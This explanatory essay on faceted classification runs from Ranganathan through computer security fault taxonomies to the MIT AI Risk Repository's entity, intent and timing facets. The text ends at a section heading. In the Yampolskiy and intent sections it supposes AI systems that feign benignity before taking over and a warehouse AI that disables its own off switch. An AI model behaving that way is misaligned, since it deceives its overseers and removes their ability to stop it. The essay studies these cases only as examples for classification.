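# Faceted taxonomies of AI risk and the MIT AI Risk Repository

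## What a faceted classification is and which overlaps it can remove

A faceted classification sorts a collection by several separate questions and describes each item by its answers to all of them. Librarians developed the method for books in the twentieth century, and online shops later adopted it for goods. Researchers now apply it to AI risks. The best-known example is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database whose compilers tag each risk by who or what causes it, whether the cause is intentional, when the risk arises and what kind of harm follows.

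Faceting is attractive because lists of AI risks tend to overlap. One danger appears under two or three headings, and two people who count "the privacy risks" get different totals. Faceting can remove one sort of overlap but not others, for logical reasons that apply to any catalogue.

A *risk* is a possible harm together with some account of how it would come about. A *taxonomy* is a set of categories with definitions and rules for putting items into them. In a *single-list scheme*, the classifier files each item under one heading in a list or tree, much as a librarian puts a book on one shelf. A *facet* is a question, such as one about intent or timing, that the classifier answers for every item. A *value* is one of the permitted answers, such as "intentional". According to O'Reilly's *Faceted Classification*, written for website designers, a classifier using a single list asks "Where do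 I put this?", while one using facets asks "How can I describe this?"

Wine is the standard example, and Michèle Hudon's encyclopedia article *Facet* quotes a version with seven facets: colour, origin, grape, year, appellation, volume and price. A merchant with a single list has to decide whether a red Rioja belongs under "red" or "Spain", but one who uses facets can record both. Hudon also shows that the word's meaning is less settled than the definition above suggests, since librarians have used "facet" both for the question (age) and for the whole set of answers (children, adolescents, adults), often in the same text.

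### From library shelves to web shops

Accounts of faceted classification usually start with S. R. Ranganathan (1892–1972), an Indian mathematician turned librarian, who published his Colon Classification in 1933. It was inspired by Meccano, a construction toy he saw in a London shop in 1924. Library schemes of the time mostly listed their subjects in advance. Ranganathan objected that nobody can foresee all the new subjects that will emerge, so librarians should instead have a set of parts they can combine to form a subject when a book on it arrives.

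Ranganathan sorted the parts of a subject into five facets: personality (roughly, the main thing a subject is about), matter, energy (actions and processes), space and time. A book on research into the X-ray treatment of lung tuberculosis in India in the 1950s gets the code L,45;421:6;253:f.44'N5. The L stands for medicine, 45 for the lungs, 421 for tuberculosis, 6 for treatment, 253 for X-rays, f for research, 44 for India and N5 for the decade. The punctuation marks show which facet comes next.

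Before Ranganathan, Otto Kaiser indexed business documents by three categories at the end of the nineteenth century, and the big decimal schemes already had standard subdivisions for place and period. But Ranganathan's version was the one that spread. In Britain, the Classification Research Group, a circle of librarians and information scientists formed in 1952, published a manifesto in 1955 calling for faceted classification as the basis of all information retrieval. One member, Brian Vickery, replaced the five facets with thirteen for science and technology. The group also allowed the same thing to belong to different facets in different fields. In Hudon's example, straw is an entity in botany, a material in construction and a product in agriculture.

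Computers then removed the method's main inconvenience. Books on a shelf have to be arranged by one facet first, so a reader who cares about the fifth must search the whole room. On a screen, as UC Berkeley's *Faceted Classification* points out, a searcher can skip facets and use the rest in any order. A camera buyer, for example, can filter by resolution, style, brand and price. In *Facet analysis*, a critical history of the tradition, Birger Hjørland suspects that many designers of such pages reinvented the method without having heard of Ranganathan.

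### What a facet has to do

Hjørland (2026), in *Orthogonality and Factorization*, takes the formal rules for facets from the classical theory of logical division, which is much older than library call numbers. No item may fit two values within a facet, every item must fit one, and all the values must come from a single principle. "Children, adolescents, adults" meets these rules if the age limits are fixed, but "children, adults, students" does not, because being a student is not an age.

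A designer can easily make any facet cover every case by adding a *residual value* such as "Other" for whatever is unclear, mixed or outside the named values. But a classifier who chooses "Other" has often recorded very little.

These rules concern one facet at a time. When a designer combines facets, they should also be independent of one another, or "orthogonal". Martin Frické's *Faceted classification* describes the standard arrangement, in which a classifier may combine any value of one facet with any value of another. Frické's later *Faceted Classification, Analysis and Search* (2017) finds that this arrangement suits the basic goods that Amazon sells, which is plausible because a shirt's size, for example, places no limit on its colour.

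Facets are logically independent if every combination of their values is possible. Statistical independence is stronger and requires that knowing an item's value on one facet doesn't help in guessing its value on another, so that the share of items with both values *a* and *b* equals the share with *a* multiplied by the share with *b*. Nationality and spoken language, Hjørland's example, are independent only in the logical sense, because a Danish citizen may speak any language but most speak Danish. He concludes that independence in real schemes is usually approximate.

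A faceted scheme that meets these demands needs fewer definitions than an equivalent single list. With four facets of 2, 2, 2 and 7 values, the designer has to write 2 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 13 definitions, and the classifier can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 56 kinds of item. A single list that drew the same distinctions would need 56 headings, each with its own definition. The advantage grows with every facet, because each new one adds to the number of definitions but multiplies the number of combinations. A fifth facet with three values would bring the totals to 16 definitions and 168 combinations.

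Fifty-six is the maximum number of combinations, and fewer may occur. If an item's value on one two-value facet always determined its value on another, the second facet would add no new distinctions, and only 28 combinations could occur.

### A cloned voice and an empty savings account

Suppose a fraudster collects recordings of a woman's voice from her social media accounts, clones her voice with AI, phones her bank, passes its voice check and empties her savings account. If a list of risks has the headings "malicious use", "privacy" and "economic harm", this case fits all three, because the fraudster meant to do harm, took personal data without permission and stole money. Classifiers who have to pick one heading will pick by habit, and their habits may differ.

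We can tag the same case on four facets: actor (human or AI system), intent (intentional or unintentional), timing (before or after the AI system's release) and harm (seven kinds, including privacy and economic harm). The actor is human, because the fraudster decided everything the program did. The fraud was intentional and took place after release, so the case gets one value on each of the first three facets. It still gets two values on harm, privacy and economic harm.

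So three competing headings have come down to two competing values. The count stops there because the original muddle contained two different faults.

One kind of overlap, *mixed-principle overlap*, occurs when headings classify items by different principles. "Malicious use" describes what somebody intended, while "privacy" and "economic harm" describe what the victim suffered. An item can therefore fit under both kinds of heading, just as a wine can be both red and Spanish. Faceting removes this overlap without any change to the definitions, because intent gets its own facet and "intentional" no longer competes with "privacy" for the item.

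The other fault is *boundary overlap*, where an item fits two values of the same facet. Privacy harm and economic harm are both kinds of harm, and the fraud caused both. These headings already overlapped in the single list, and moving them into their own facet doesn't remove the overlap.

A designer can address boundary overlap, but there are tradeoffs. A rule of precedence ("tag the largest loss") gives each item one value but discards a true fact about the case. Allowing several harm tags keeps that fact, but the shares no longer add up to 100 percent, and seven values allow 127 different sets of tags instead of seven. The designer can also split harm into two facets, one for the infringed right and one for the resulting loss. This would work well for the cloned voice. Such a split shows that "harm" combined two questions, so part of what looked like boundary overlap was actually mixed-principle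 overlap.

Splitting facets cannot remove every overlap. The customer who loses her savings may also lose sleep, and both belong under the same facet because both are losses. Someone who keeps splitting until every value is its own yes-or-no facet ends up with a checklist, and each yes-or-no question still has borderline cases.

Sometimes the problem is in the item being tagged. An entry such as "voice cloning enables bank fraud and wears down trust in the telephone" is a *bundled item*. It combines an intentional theft with an unplanned side effect, so neither value of the intent facet fits the whole entry. Causal chains create the same problem. For example, a company might carelessly build a cloning tool without safeguards, and a criminal might then use it to take a customer's money. The careless step comes before release and the deliberate one after it, so no single value for intent or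 timing fits both. If anything, a single list handles such an entry better, because a broad heading like "fraud" can cover the whole chain. The remedy is to split the entry into separate risks before anyone tags it. The choice of facets can't do this editorial work, although a tagger who can't settle on a value will at least notice that the entry needs splitting.

The last problem is *dependent facets*, where the value on one facet largely predicts the value on another. A single list can't have this problem because it has only one facet. If the designer renames "economic harm" as "fraud", the tag already implies intent, since nobody commits fraud by accident. Four of the 56 combinations become impossible, which is a small loss. A worse effect is that an analyst may later cross harm with intent and report that fraud is overwhelmingly intentional, when that result comes from the designer's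 definitions. Other dependencies are real facts about the world and worth finding, but both kinds look the same in a table of counts.

Hjørland uses a simplified version of the Colon Classification's tuberculosis book to show how dependence between facets affects searches. A searcher who treats disease, organ and treatment as independent will ask for records that mention tuberculosis, lungs and X-rays. The search misses studies indexed under the ready-made heading for radiotherapy of pulmonary tuberculosis, because those records need not contain all three parts. It also returns many papers on X-rays used for diagnosis rather than treatment. In medicine, pulmonary tuberculosis is one disease, and the role of the X-ray depends on what the doctor is using it for. Hjørland concludes that designers can remove dependence between facets to some extent, but that doing so often breaks up concepts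 that specialists use whole. Fraud looks like such a concept, because a classification can separate deceit, intent and loss, but a fraud investigator wants the cases that combine them.

### Who chooses the questions

The discussion so far takes the facets as given, and Hjørland's larger criticism of the faceted tradition is that it does the same. We can use logic to check whether the values of a facet exclude one another, but not to find the facets themselves. He compares this with chemistry. The formula H₂O looks like a tidy analysis of water into its parts, but chemists had to discover those parts. In antiquity the accepted elements were earth, air, fire and water, and a classifier who combined them rigorously would still have been wrong.

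Hjørland (2014) argues in *Is Facet Analysis Based on Rationalism?* that facet analysis has no well-developed empirical method and ignores the theories, cultures and values that go into any classification. He illustrates the second point with two Danish histories of music, one Marxist and the other concerned with composers and styles, which divide the same past into different periods. A librarian who uses either set of periods as the values of a "time" facet also adopts the view of music history behind it, perhaps without noticing.

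The cloned voice can be treated the same way. Actor, intent and timing are sensible facets for someone who wants to know whom to stop and when, but they leave out the bank, which accepted a voice as a password. A banking regulator would probably want a facet for the safeguard that failed, and would have little use for the distinction between human and AI. Even whether "harm" is one facet or two, which determined whether the remaining overlap could be removed, depends on whether one sees a privacy violation as a harm in itself or as a step towards one.

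Facet analysts have a fair answer to part of this objection. Raghavan (2024), in *Facet, Facet Analysis and Facet-Analytic Theory*, grants that the approach is rationalist but says that Ranganathan chose his categories pragmatically, as helpful and adequate for a given purpose. Louise Spiteri's simplified version of the tradition's rules, which Hudon summarises, also requires facets to reflect the purpose, subject and scope of the scheme. Vickery wrote in 1959 that nobody can group the terms of a new field in advance, and that the classifier has to begin by examining the field's literature.

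Hjørland replies that Vickery never explained how to get from a body of literature to a set of categories. He also thinks a designer can call a scheme pragmatic only after stating which goals and values it should serve, and he finds no such statement in Ranganathan. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is a weaker complaint than the one he started with. If facets may serve a purpose, a designer can meet the objection by naming the purpose and showing that the facets serve it, so the objection becomes a standard of good practice that each scheme can pass or fail.

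One can test whether a scheme serves its purpose. Rick Szostak has argued this to Hjørland for almost two decades, including in *Some Reflections on the State of the Field of Knowledge Organization* (2026), in defence of a related method that classifies by the phenomena people study. His test is whether the scheme is good enough to guide users to what they need, which he thinks no theory of concepts can settle in advance. He cites comparisons, which he ran with one other person, in which his own scheme described subjects more precisely than an established library classification without longer codes. He agrees that others should run more.

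The first Cranfield experiments, an early comparison of indexing systems, included a faceted scheme. Vickery, who was sympathetic to facets, reported that it did worse than the other systems tested. Its success rate rose to 83 percent in a supplementary test with several entries in the file for each topic, and he took the results as support for the claim that improved faceted schemes retrieve as well as other systems.

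## Fault classifications in computing

Computer engineers classified faults by when they arose and whether they were intentional long before anyone catalogued AI risks. Their first collections, however, used a single list of categories. In the mid-1970s, the RISOS project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratories sorted operating system flaws into seven categories, such as "incomplete parameter validation" and "exploitable logic error". The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California recorded more than 100 errors and eventually settled on four categories, but it never published its database, which no longer exists.

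Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) recount this history in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, then classify flaws by how they entered the system (genesis), when they entered (time of introduction) and where in the system they are (location). They tagged 50 published flaws on all three facets. Genesis and time of introduction closely resemble the intent and timing facets of the MIT repository.

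The team asked whether flaws were accidental or deliberate because the answer affects how an organisation should spend its money. If most flaws are accidents, it should spend more on code review and testing. If people plant most of them, it may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers and pay for penetration tests. The team would not have objected to Hjørland's demand that designers state their purpose, since it wrote that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory of the universe" its specimens come from.

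### Fifty security flaws

The genesis facet divides flaws into intentional and inadvertent, and intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious. In one malicious case, a disgruntled employee wrote "time bomb" programs to destroy large portions of his employer's data, and triggered one after the company fired him.

Time of introduction has three main values: development, maintenance and operation. A flaw in Multics, an early time-sharing system, let users run certain instructions with the protection checks switched off. The manufacturer found that its engineers had introduced the flaw while fixing another hardware problem, so it is tagged "maintenance".

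Classifying a flaw by location shows reviewers which part of the system to search. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, described how to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's source code into something a machine can run. The altered compiler adds a secret password to the login program and copies the tampering into each new version of itself. A reviewer would not find the password in the login program's source code, because the compiler adds it later. The team therefore classified the flaw as being in the compiler, although it noted that one could count the secret password as a separate flaw.

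Of the 50 flaws, 32 were inadvertent and 18 intentional, and 10 of the intentional flaws were malicious. Developers introduced 38 of the 50 before release, while 3 arose in maintenance and 9 in operation. Landwehr and colleagues warn against generalising from these numbers because they chose the cases for variety rather than at random.

The case lists show that genesis and time are related, which the totals do not. Nine of the ten malicious flaws date from operation, and none of the other 40 do. If the two facets were statistically independent, we would expect about two of the ten to date from operation (10 × 9/50 = 1.8). The definitions explain part of the dependence, since the team defined "operation" to include unauthorised changes and gave a virus as its example.

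Most of those nine may not belong in the collection. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, a later scheme for security tools, repeats an objection by a critic named Howard that the flaw is the defect that let a virus in, not the virus. Without the nine viruses and other Trojan horses (programs that pose as something useful), only the employee's time bomb would remain under "operation", and Landwehr and colleagues admit they cannot tell what technical flaw, if any, made that attack possible.

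Classifying faults by intent caused a different kind of problem. The TENEX operating system checked a password one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake. A user could place a guess in memory so that its next character lay just beyond the part the machine had loaded. If the system tried to load the next part, the characters before it were correct. The user could therefore work out the password one character at a time, so an eight-letter password took at most 208 guesses (8 × 26) instead of about 209 billion (26⁸).

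Landwehr and colleagues tagged this flaw intentional and non-malicious, and added that it could also count as inadvertent. The programmer chose the quick method of checking but presumably did not intend to give passwords away. Landwehr and colleagues attach the same kind of note to at least three other cases. This boundary overlap arises because "intentional" can describe either the act or its consequence.

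### Eight viewpoints and 31 classes

Ten years later Landwehr joined Avižienis, Laprie and a third specialist in reliable computing on a broader scheme, which covers broken hardware and operators' mistakes as well as security. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) defines a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error in a system's state. It classifies faults by eight "viewpoints", which are facets with two values each. The questions below paraphrase the definitions in *Threats to dependability*, a set of lecture slides on the scheme.

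| Viewpoint | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | When did the fault arise? | Development / operational |
| System boundaries | Did it start inside the system? | Internal / external |
| Phenomenological cause | Did people take part in causing it? | Natural / human-made |
| Dimension | What does it affect? | Hardware / software |
| Objective | Did someone want to do harm? | Malicious / non-malicious |
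| Intent | Did someone knowingly choose the action? | Deliberate / non-deliberate |
| Capability | Did the person or organisation lack the competence for the job? | Accidental / incompetence |
| Persistence | Does it last until someone repairs it? | Permanent / transient |

The new scheme separates wanting harm from choosing an action, which partly settles the TENEX case. If the programmer knowingly chose the quick check, the fault is deliberate and non-malicious. The old boundary overlap therefore came partly from combining two questions in one facet. The classifier still has to find out what the programmer knew. Capability is even harder to determine, and Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether a serious fault came from incompetence.

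Eight questions with two answers each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which the 2004 paper keeps 31 as "likely". Many of the others make no sense. A cosmic ray has no objective, intent or competence, so three viewpoints do not apply to natural faults. Intent and capability do not apply to malicious faults either, because anyone who sets out to do harm acts deliberately. We can count what remains for each kind of fault:

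| Kind of fault | Viewpoints still open | Possible combinations | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Human-made, malicious | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Human-made, non-malicious | 6 | 64 | 20 |
| Total | | 96 | 31 |

The number of combinations falls from 256 to 96 because some questions don't apply. The further fall to 31 reflects definitions and judgements about how computers fail. Natural faults, for example, affect only hardware. Every development fault in the scheme is internal and permanent, so classifying a fault as "development" also answers two other questions. Avižienis and colleagues expect that others may identify more combinations.

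So the eight viewpoints are far from independent. They distinguish 31 classes, whereas eight independent two-valued facets could distinguish 256 and five could distinguish 32. Overlapping viewpoints can still be useful, since an engineer may want to know both that a fault is natural and that it affects hardware, even if the first fact implies the second.

The 2004 scheme handles causal chains better than the 1994 one. When an intruder uses a script to exploit a programming mistake, the 2004 paper counts two faults. The mistake is an internal, non-malicious development fault, and the use of the script is an external, malicious operational fault. Tagging each fault separately solves the problem of bundled items and also addresses the complaint about viruses.

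Analysts still have to decide how far back to trace a failure's causes. *Dependability and its Threats*, a slide presentation by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, covers failures from non-malicious faults in large controlled systems such as airliners and the telephone network. It attributes 40 to 50 percent of them to human interactions, including mistakes, and only 15 to 20 percent to development faults. According to a footnote, however, analysts can often trace the human interactions to development faults. A manager who reads only the percentages might retrain the operators when it would be better to redesign the controls.

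Engineers use the classes mainly to choose defences. The lecture slides recommend a spare battery for short power cuts and retrying when a network drops out briefly, because both faults are transient. A permanent fault calls for a spare component. Correlations between viewpoints hardly matter for this purpose, as long as engineers classify the fault's persistence correctly.

### One flaw under several headings

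Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, dispute the two schemes' assumption that a classifier can describe a flaw in one correct way. They require a taxonomy to give each flaw a unique place, and they test three earlier schemes, including RISOS and Protection Analysis, on two security flaws. Each flaw fits several classes in all three schemes. The class depends on how abstractly the classifier describes the flaw and whether the description takes the viewpoint of the attacked program, the attacker or the operating system.

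An example from the 1994 appendix is a flaw in some versions of Unix, where the command for making a directory ran with full system privileges and worked in two steps. It created the directory under the system's ownership and then transferred ownership to the user. An attacker could pause the command between the steps and replace the new directory with a link of the same name to the system's password file. When the command resumed, it made the attacker the owner of the password file.

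Protection Analysis had four categories: domain, validation, naming and serialization errors. This flaw fits up to three of them. It is a serialization error because something interrupted two steps that belonged together, a naming error because the name came to stand for a different file, and arguably a validation error because the command never checked what it was about to hand over. Landwehr and colleagues write that, at the level of design, the real flaw is a missing facility in the operating system, which offered no way to do both steps at once.

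Bishop and Bailey's objection also applies to the faceted 1994 scheme, although their targets were schemes without separate facets for time and intent. Landwehr and colleagues took their categories of inadvertent flaws mainly from the single lists in RISOS and Protection Analysis and placed them inside the genesis facet, where they still overlap. The directory flaw could even be classed as either intentional or inadvertent, because the developer probably knew about the gap but had no way to close it.

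In *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop (1999) tried to avoid having to choose a class for each vulnerability by breaking it into "primitive conditions". For the directory flaw, these might be that the command runs with full privileges, that a user can interrupt it, and that the user can reassign the name in the meantime. A flaw can have several conditions at once, and a defender who prevents any one of them stops the attack. The drawbacks are a longer list of things to check and the need to decide what counts as a single condition.

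### Testing whether classifiers agree

IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme for ordinary software bugs, was designed to reduce guesswork by classifiers. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) object to asking programmers at what stage a bug entered the product, because the answers are opinions. They instead ask what the programmer changed to fix the bug. This facet, "defect type", has eight values: function, assignment, interface, checking, timing/serialization, build/package/merge, documentation and algorithm. Managers then infer the stage from the type. For instance, a function defect affects a significant capability and suggests that the bug entered during high-level design.

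Landwehr and colleagues' appendix gives the objection some support, since the team put question marks beside the time of introduction for several flaws because they lacked design records. IBM's indirect method was also informative in a pilot on a component with a troubled history. Function defects rose to almost half of all defects in the last period before release, when they should have been rare. Chillarege and colleagues conclude that the component needed another design review more than extra testing.

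"Orthogonal" means something slightly different here than it does in Frické. It mainly requires the values of one facet to be distinct and to point to different parts of the development process. Chillarege and colleagues argue that distinct values reduce human error, which one can test by having two people classify the same bugs.

The usual measure of coder agreement is Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two inspectors each label 80 percent of bugs "documentation" and 20 percent "function". Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68 percent. If they actually agree on 84 percent, kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

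κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) adopts guidelines that rate values below 0.4 as inadequate, those above 0.6 as good and those above 0.75 as excellent. Our two inspectors agree 84 percent of the time, but their kappa falls short of "good".

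El Emam and Wieczorek studied code inspections at a German company writing a data-analysis program of about 30,000 lines. Three inspectors worked in two pairs, and one member of each pair had written the code. Each inspector searched for defects and classified them alone, with a checklist, before the pair met. Their adapted list of 11 defect types omitted "algorithm" and "timing/serialization" and added types such as "data" and "naming conventions".

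The first pair of inspectors logged 432 defects and the second 173, but only 99 and 41 of these were found by both inspectors in the pair. On these shared defects, kappa was 0.66 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second. The first pair tended to confuse "data" with "assignment", and merging the two types raised its kappa to 0.73. Merging reduces the overlap between types but loses a distinction, so El Emam and Wieczorek suggest either merging the two or defining them more sharply.

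A second study found much less agreement. Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin (2004) had eight people classify 30 faults independently, to see whether a project could hand the work to outsiders. They concluded that the material they had provided was not good enough to produce agreement. Falessi and Cantone note in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* (2006) that both studies examined IBM's scheme and measured agreement with kappa.

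The German inspectors had the advantage of knowing the program, having the code in front of them and following a checklist fitted to the project. The study could also count only defects that both members of a pair had noticed, which may have been the more obvious ones. Documentation problems, which are presumably easy to recognise, made up about two-thirds of the 41 defects used to calculate the higher kappa. El Emam and Wieczorek tried to correct for the missing defects with a simulation, in which kappa almost never fell below 0.6. But they assumed that inspectors would have classified the defects they missed much as they classified those they found.

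The two studies used different people and different material, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. They do show that a kappa value applies to particular people working on particular material, so a good result for one team does not establish that another can use the scheme reliably. This matters for a scheme that stays in use for a long time, as IBM's defect types have. Rahman and Elder (2019) used them with 89 raters, 27 years after the original paper, to classify bugs in scripts that configure computers automatically.

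## Entity, intent and timing in the MIT AI Risk Repository

Landwehr's team and the German inspectors classified defects in real programs. The compilers of the MIT AI Risk Repository ask similar questions about intent and timing, but they classify headings and short descriptions from other people's lists of AI risks. Many of these risks have never happened, so a coder must judge from the wording alone whether they would be intentional.

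### From published lists to a database

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads the project. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers had produced many taxonomies of AI risk without coordinating them. For example, "privacy" refers to different harms in different lists. The team set out to collect the existing lists and build a common frame of reference from them.

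In April 2024, researchers building the MIT AI Risk Repository searched the academic database Scopus and seven preprint servers for works that combined a term for AI, a term such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 articles. Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from a reader's decisions which articles to show next. They stopped when the program no longer turned up relevant articles, leaving 9,343 unscreened.

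The team nearly missed an important paper because of this shortcut. It already knew of four papers it wanted, and the program's first ranking model placed one of them several thousand places down the queue. The team switched to another model, which brought that paper up within two records.

The team read 91 full texts and kept 43 documents. Only 21 of these came from the search, while 13 came from following citations and 9 from expert suggestions. The team left out works confined to one country, one industry or one category of risk.

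Five authors then copied each framework's categories and subcategories into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and page numbers. Each entry in the database is therefore a category or subcategory from one framework. A framework with a category for "privacy risks" and a subcategory for leaks of personal data contributes two entries. Three successive frameworks from the same group at Google DeepMind each contribute their own entries. Percentages of entries show how often these documents mention a kind of risk, but do not measure how likely or severe it is.

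The first version of the repository, released in August 2024, held 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists 13 frameworks added in December 2024, 9 in April 2025 and 9 in December 2025. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), published in *Patterns* in March, reports 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

The frameworks differ greatly in length. The nine from April 2025 brought about 600 entries, or some 67 each, compared with 18 each in the first version. If that figure is right, nine documents supply roughly a third of the database. (The update's rounded additions sum to more than 1,725, so some of them must be too high.)

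The team classified the entries using *best-fit framework synthesis*. In this method, researchers choose the published scheme that best suits their purpose, code some of their data with it, look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, and revise the scheme. They repeat this until the scheme fits the data. This is faster than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the borrowed scheme influences all the later analysis.

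The team soon found that a single scheme would not work, because some frameworks classified how risks arise while others classified hazards and harms. A heading like "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" does not fit in a list that contains "noisy training data". This is mixed-principle overlap on the scale of whole frameworks. The team removed it by putting harms in the Domain Taxonomy and causes in the Causal Taxonomy, whose three facets are entity, intent and timing.

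### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

Slattery and colleagues began their classification of causes with a scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies how and when an AI system becomes dangerous, using a grid of four causes and two timings. Slattery and colleagues cite the version from a 2016 conference workshop. They chose the scheme because it was simple, comprehensive and clear enough in its definitions, and because the paper was the fifth most cited document in their collection.

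The letters below are Yampolskiy's, with one of his examples for each pathway.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | (a) A saboteur alters the code | (c) Designers give the system goals at odds with human values | (e) Astronomers extract a complete AI from an alien signal | (g) A self-improving system starts to pursue its own goals |
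| After deployment | (b) A hacker makes a system for curing cancer maximise cancer cases | (d) The system mishears a spoken command | (f) A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps the system friendly | (h) A system pretends to be benign for years, waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy worried most about pathways (a) and (b). He called deliberate malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, because someone who wants a dangerous system can build in all the other faults.

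He acknowledged that most of the problems he collected fit several cells of the grid, and he put each where he thought it was most likely to occur. He also acknowledged that a system could acquire dangerous properties at both stages. For AI that improves itself, he found the line between the stages "very blurry" and thought it might make more sense to divide the system's history at the point where it surpasses human intelligence.

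The grid has another weakness, which he did not mention. Its four causes mix two distinctions. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe whether somebody meant to create the danger, while "environment" and "independently" describe where it came from. The system in (h) acts both independently and on purpose, but the grid can record only one of these facts.

### Three rounds of revision

Before coding with the grid, Slattery and colleagues split Yampolskiy's causes into two facets, "cause" and "intent":

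| Yampolskiy's cause | Cause | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | External | Intentional |
| By mistake | External | Unintentional |
| Environment | External | Environmental |
| Independently | Internal | Unintentional |

They also added the values "both" and "unclear" to each facet, including timing. This turned eight pathways into 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 possible combinations. Some of the new combinations were useful. For instance, none of the eight pathways combines "internal" with "intentional", but that combination describes the system that pretends to be benign.

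Three authors tried this version on a set of risks and had trouble with "cause", because the word seemed to cover intent and timing too. In practice, they had mostly been recording who or what acted, so they proposed renaming the facet "actor", with the values AI, human, other and ambiguous. "Other" would cover risks that come from something other than AI or humans (one document mentions aliens). "Ambiguous" would cover vague descriptions and replace "unclear", which coders could too easily confuse with "unintentional".

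The same trial led them to move "environmental" out of intent. Coders had always used it to record that nobody was acting, which belongs under entity. They could code the intent in all these cases as "unintentional".

After coding another set, two authors proposed cutting every facet to three values. Most risks that were clearly described fitted one of two main values, such as human or AI, so a single "Other" could cover the rest. This simplified the coding by merging "both", "ambiguous" and "environmental" into "Other", but it also removed the distinction between other and ambiguous actors that the team had drawn one round earlier.

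Four experts and potential users then reviewed the scheme. One objected that "actor" confuses AI agents with AI tools, because people use guns to kill people, but guns are not actors. The team changed the name to the more neutral "entity", although a coder still has to choose between "human" and "AI" when a person uses AI as a tool to do harm. Two coders found the definitions of intent underspecified, so the team made them more detailed and less circular. An expert also asked the team to add severity and probability, which it left for future work.

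The final scheme has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations and the following definitions, slightly shortened:

| Facet | Value | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | Something else causes the risk, or the cause is ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
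| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The source does not clearly specify the intent |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | The source does not clearly specify the time |

Yampolskiy never defined deployment. The team takes it to begin when end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

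"Other" covers more than its definitions suggest, because coders also use it for any risk that fits both main values. One entry concerns the electricity, water and rare metals that generative models need. Developers use these in both training and operation, so the risk clearly fits both timing values. Coders gave it the same timing value, "Other", as "resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", a heading that doesn't mention time. Coders could distinguish these cases in the first operational version, but users of the final database have to read the entries to do so.

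The rule makes the values mutually exclusive, as Slattery and colleagues intended, by assigning every case where they overlap to the residual value. The overlap still exists, but it is no longer visible in the codes.

The meaning of timing also changed. Yampolskiy asked when a system *becomes dangerous*, whereas the final definitions use when the risk *occurs*. A saboteur's code makes a system dangerous before release but may hurt nobody until afterwards. One of the team's examples of a pre-deployment risk, a vulnerability that results from a coding error, fits Yampolskiy's criterion better than the new one, since attackers would probably exploit it after release.

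### Whose goal makes a risk intentional

The definitions of intent refer to "pursuing a goal" but do not specify whose goal. In describing their method, Slattery and colleagues refer to an entity pursuing a goal, presumably the entity that causes the risk. Whose goal it is matters little when a criminal uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, because the criminal is the entity and the fraud is the goal, but it matters a great deal when the entity is an AI system.

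A coder could sometimes defend either value for intent, depending on whether the outcome is judged by the developers' goals or the system's. Suppose a company trains a system to maximise a warehouse's output, and the system disables its own off switch because a stopped warehouse ships nothing. The outcome is unintentional by the developers' goals, since they did not expect it, but intentional by the system's goal, since it was trying to stay switched on.

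The project has used both readings. When the team first translated Yampolskiy's grid, it coded "independently" as unintentional, which is how the developers would see it. In the final coding, 52 percent of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values are labeled intentional. The two groups of risks are not identical, but both center on systems that act against their makers' wishes.

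Filtering by intent without also filtering by entity can easily mislead, because the repository codes some actions by AI systems as intentional. About 35 percent of all coded entries are intentional, and intentional entries with an AI system as the entity make up about 8 percent of the total. Someone who filters for "intentional" to find criminals and saboteurs would therefore get nearly a quarter of their results about AI systems instead. Filtering for "unintentional" to find outcomes that developers never wanted would miss more than half of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals.

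Avižienis and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their fault scheme by asking about objectives and intent only for faults people caused. A risk scheme that allows AI systems to have goals could instead ask whether any person expected the outcome and whether the system was aiming at it. In the warehouse example, no person expected the outcome, but the system was aiming at it. Coders would then have to decide when an AI system has a goal at all, which is doubtful for a chatbot that repeats a slur from its training data. The existing definitions already require this decision implicitly. If coders mark the slur as "AI" and "unintentional", they more plausibly have the developer's goal in mind than the chatbot's.

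### How many entries have a complete profile

The database more than doubled between the two papers, but the shares of most values moved only a little:

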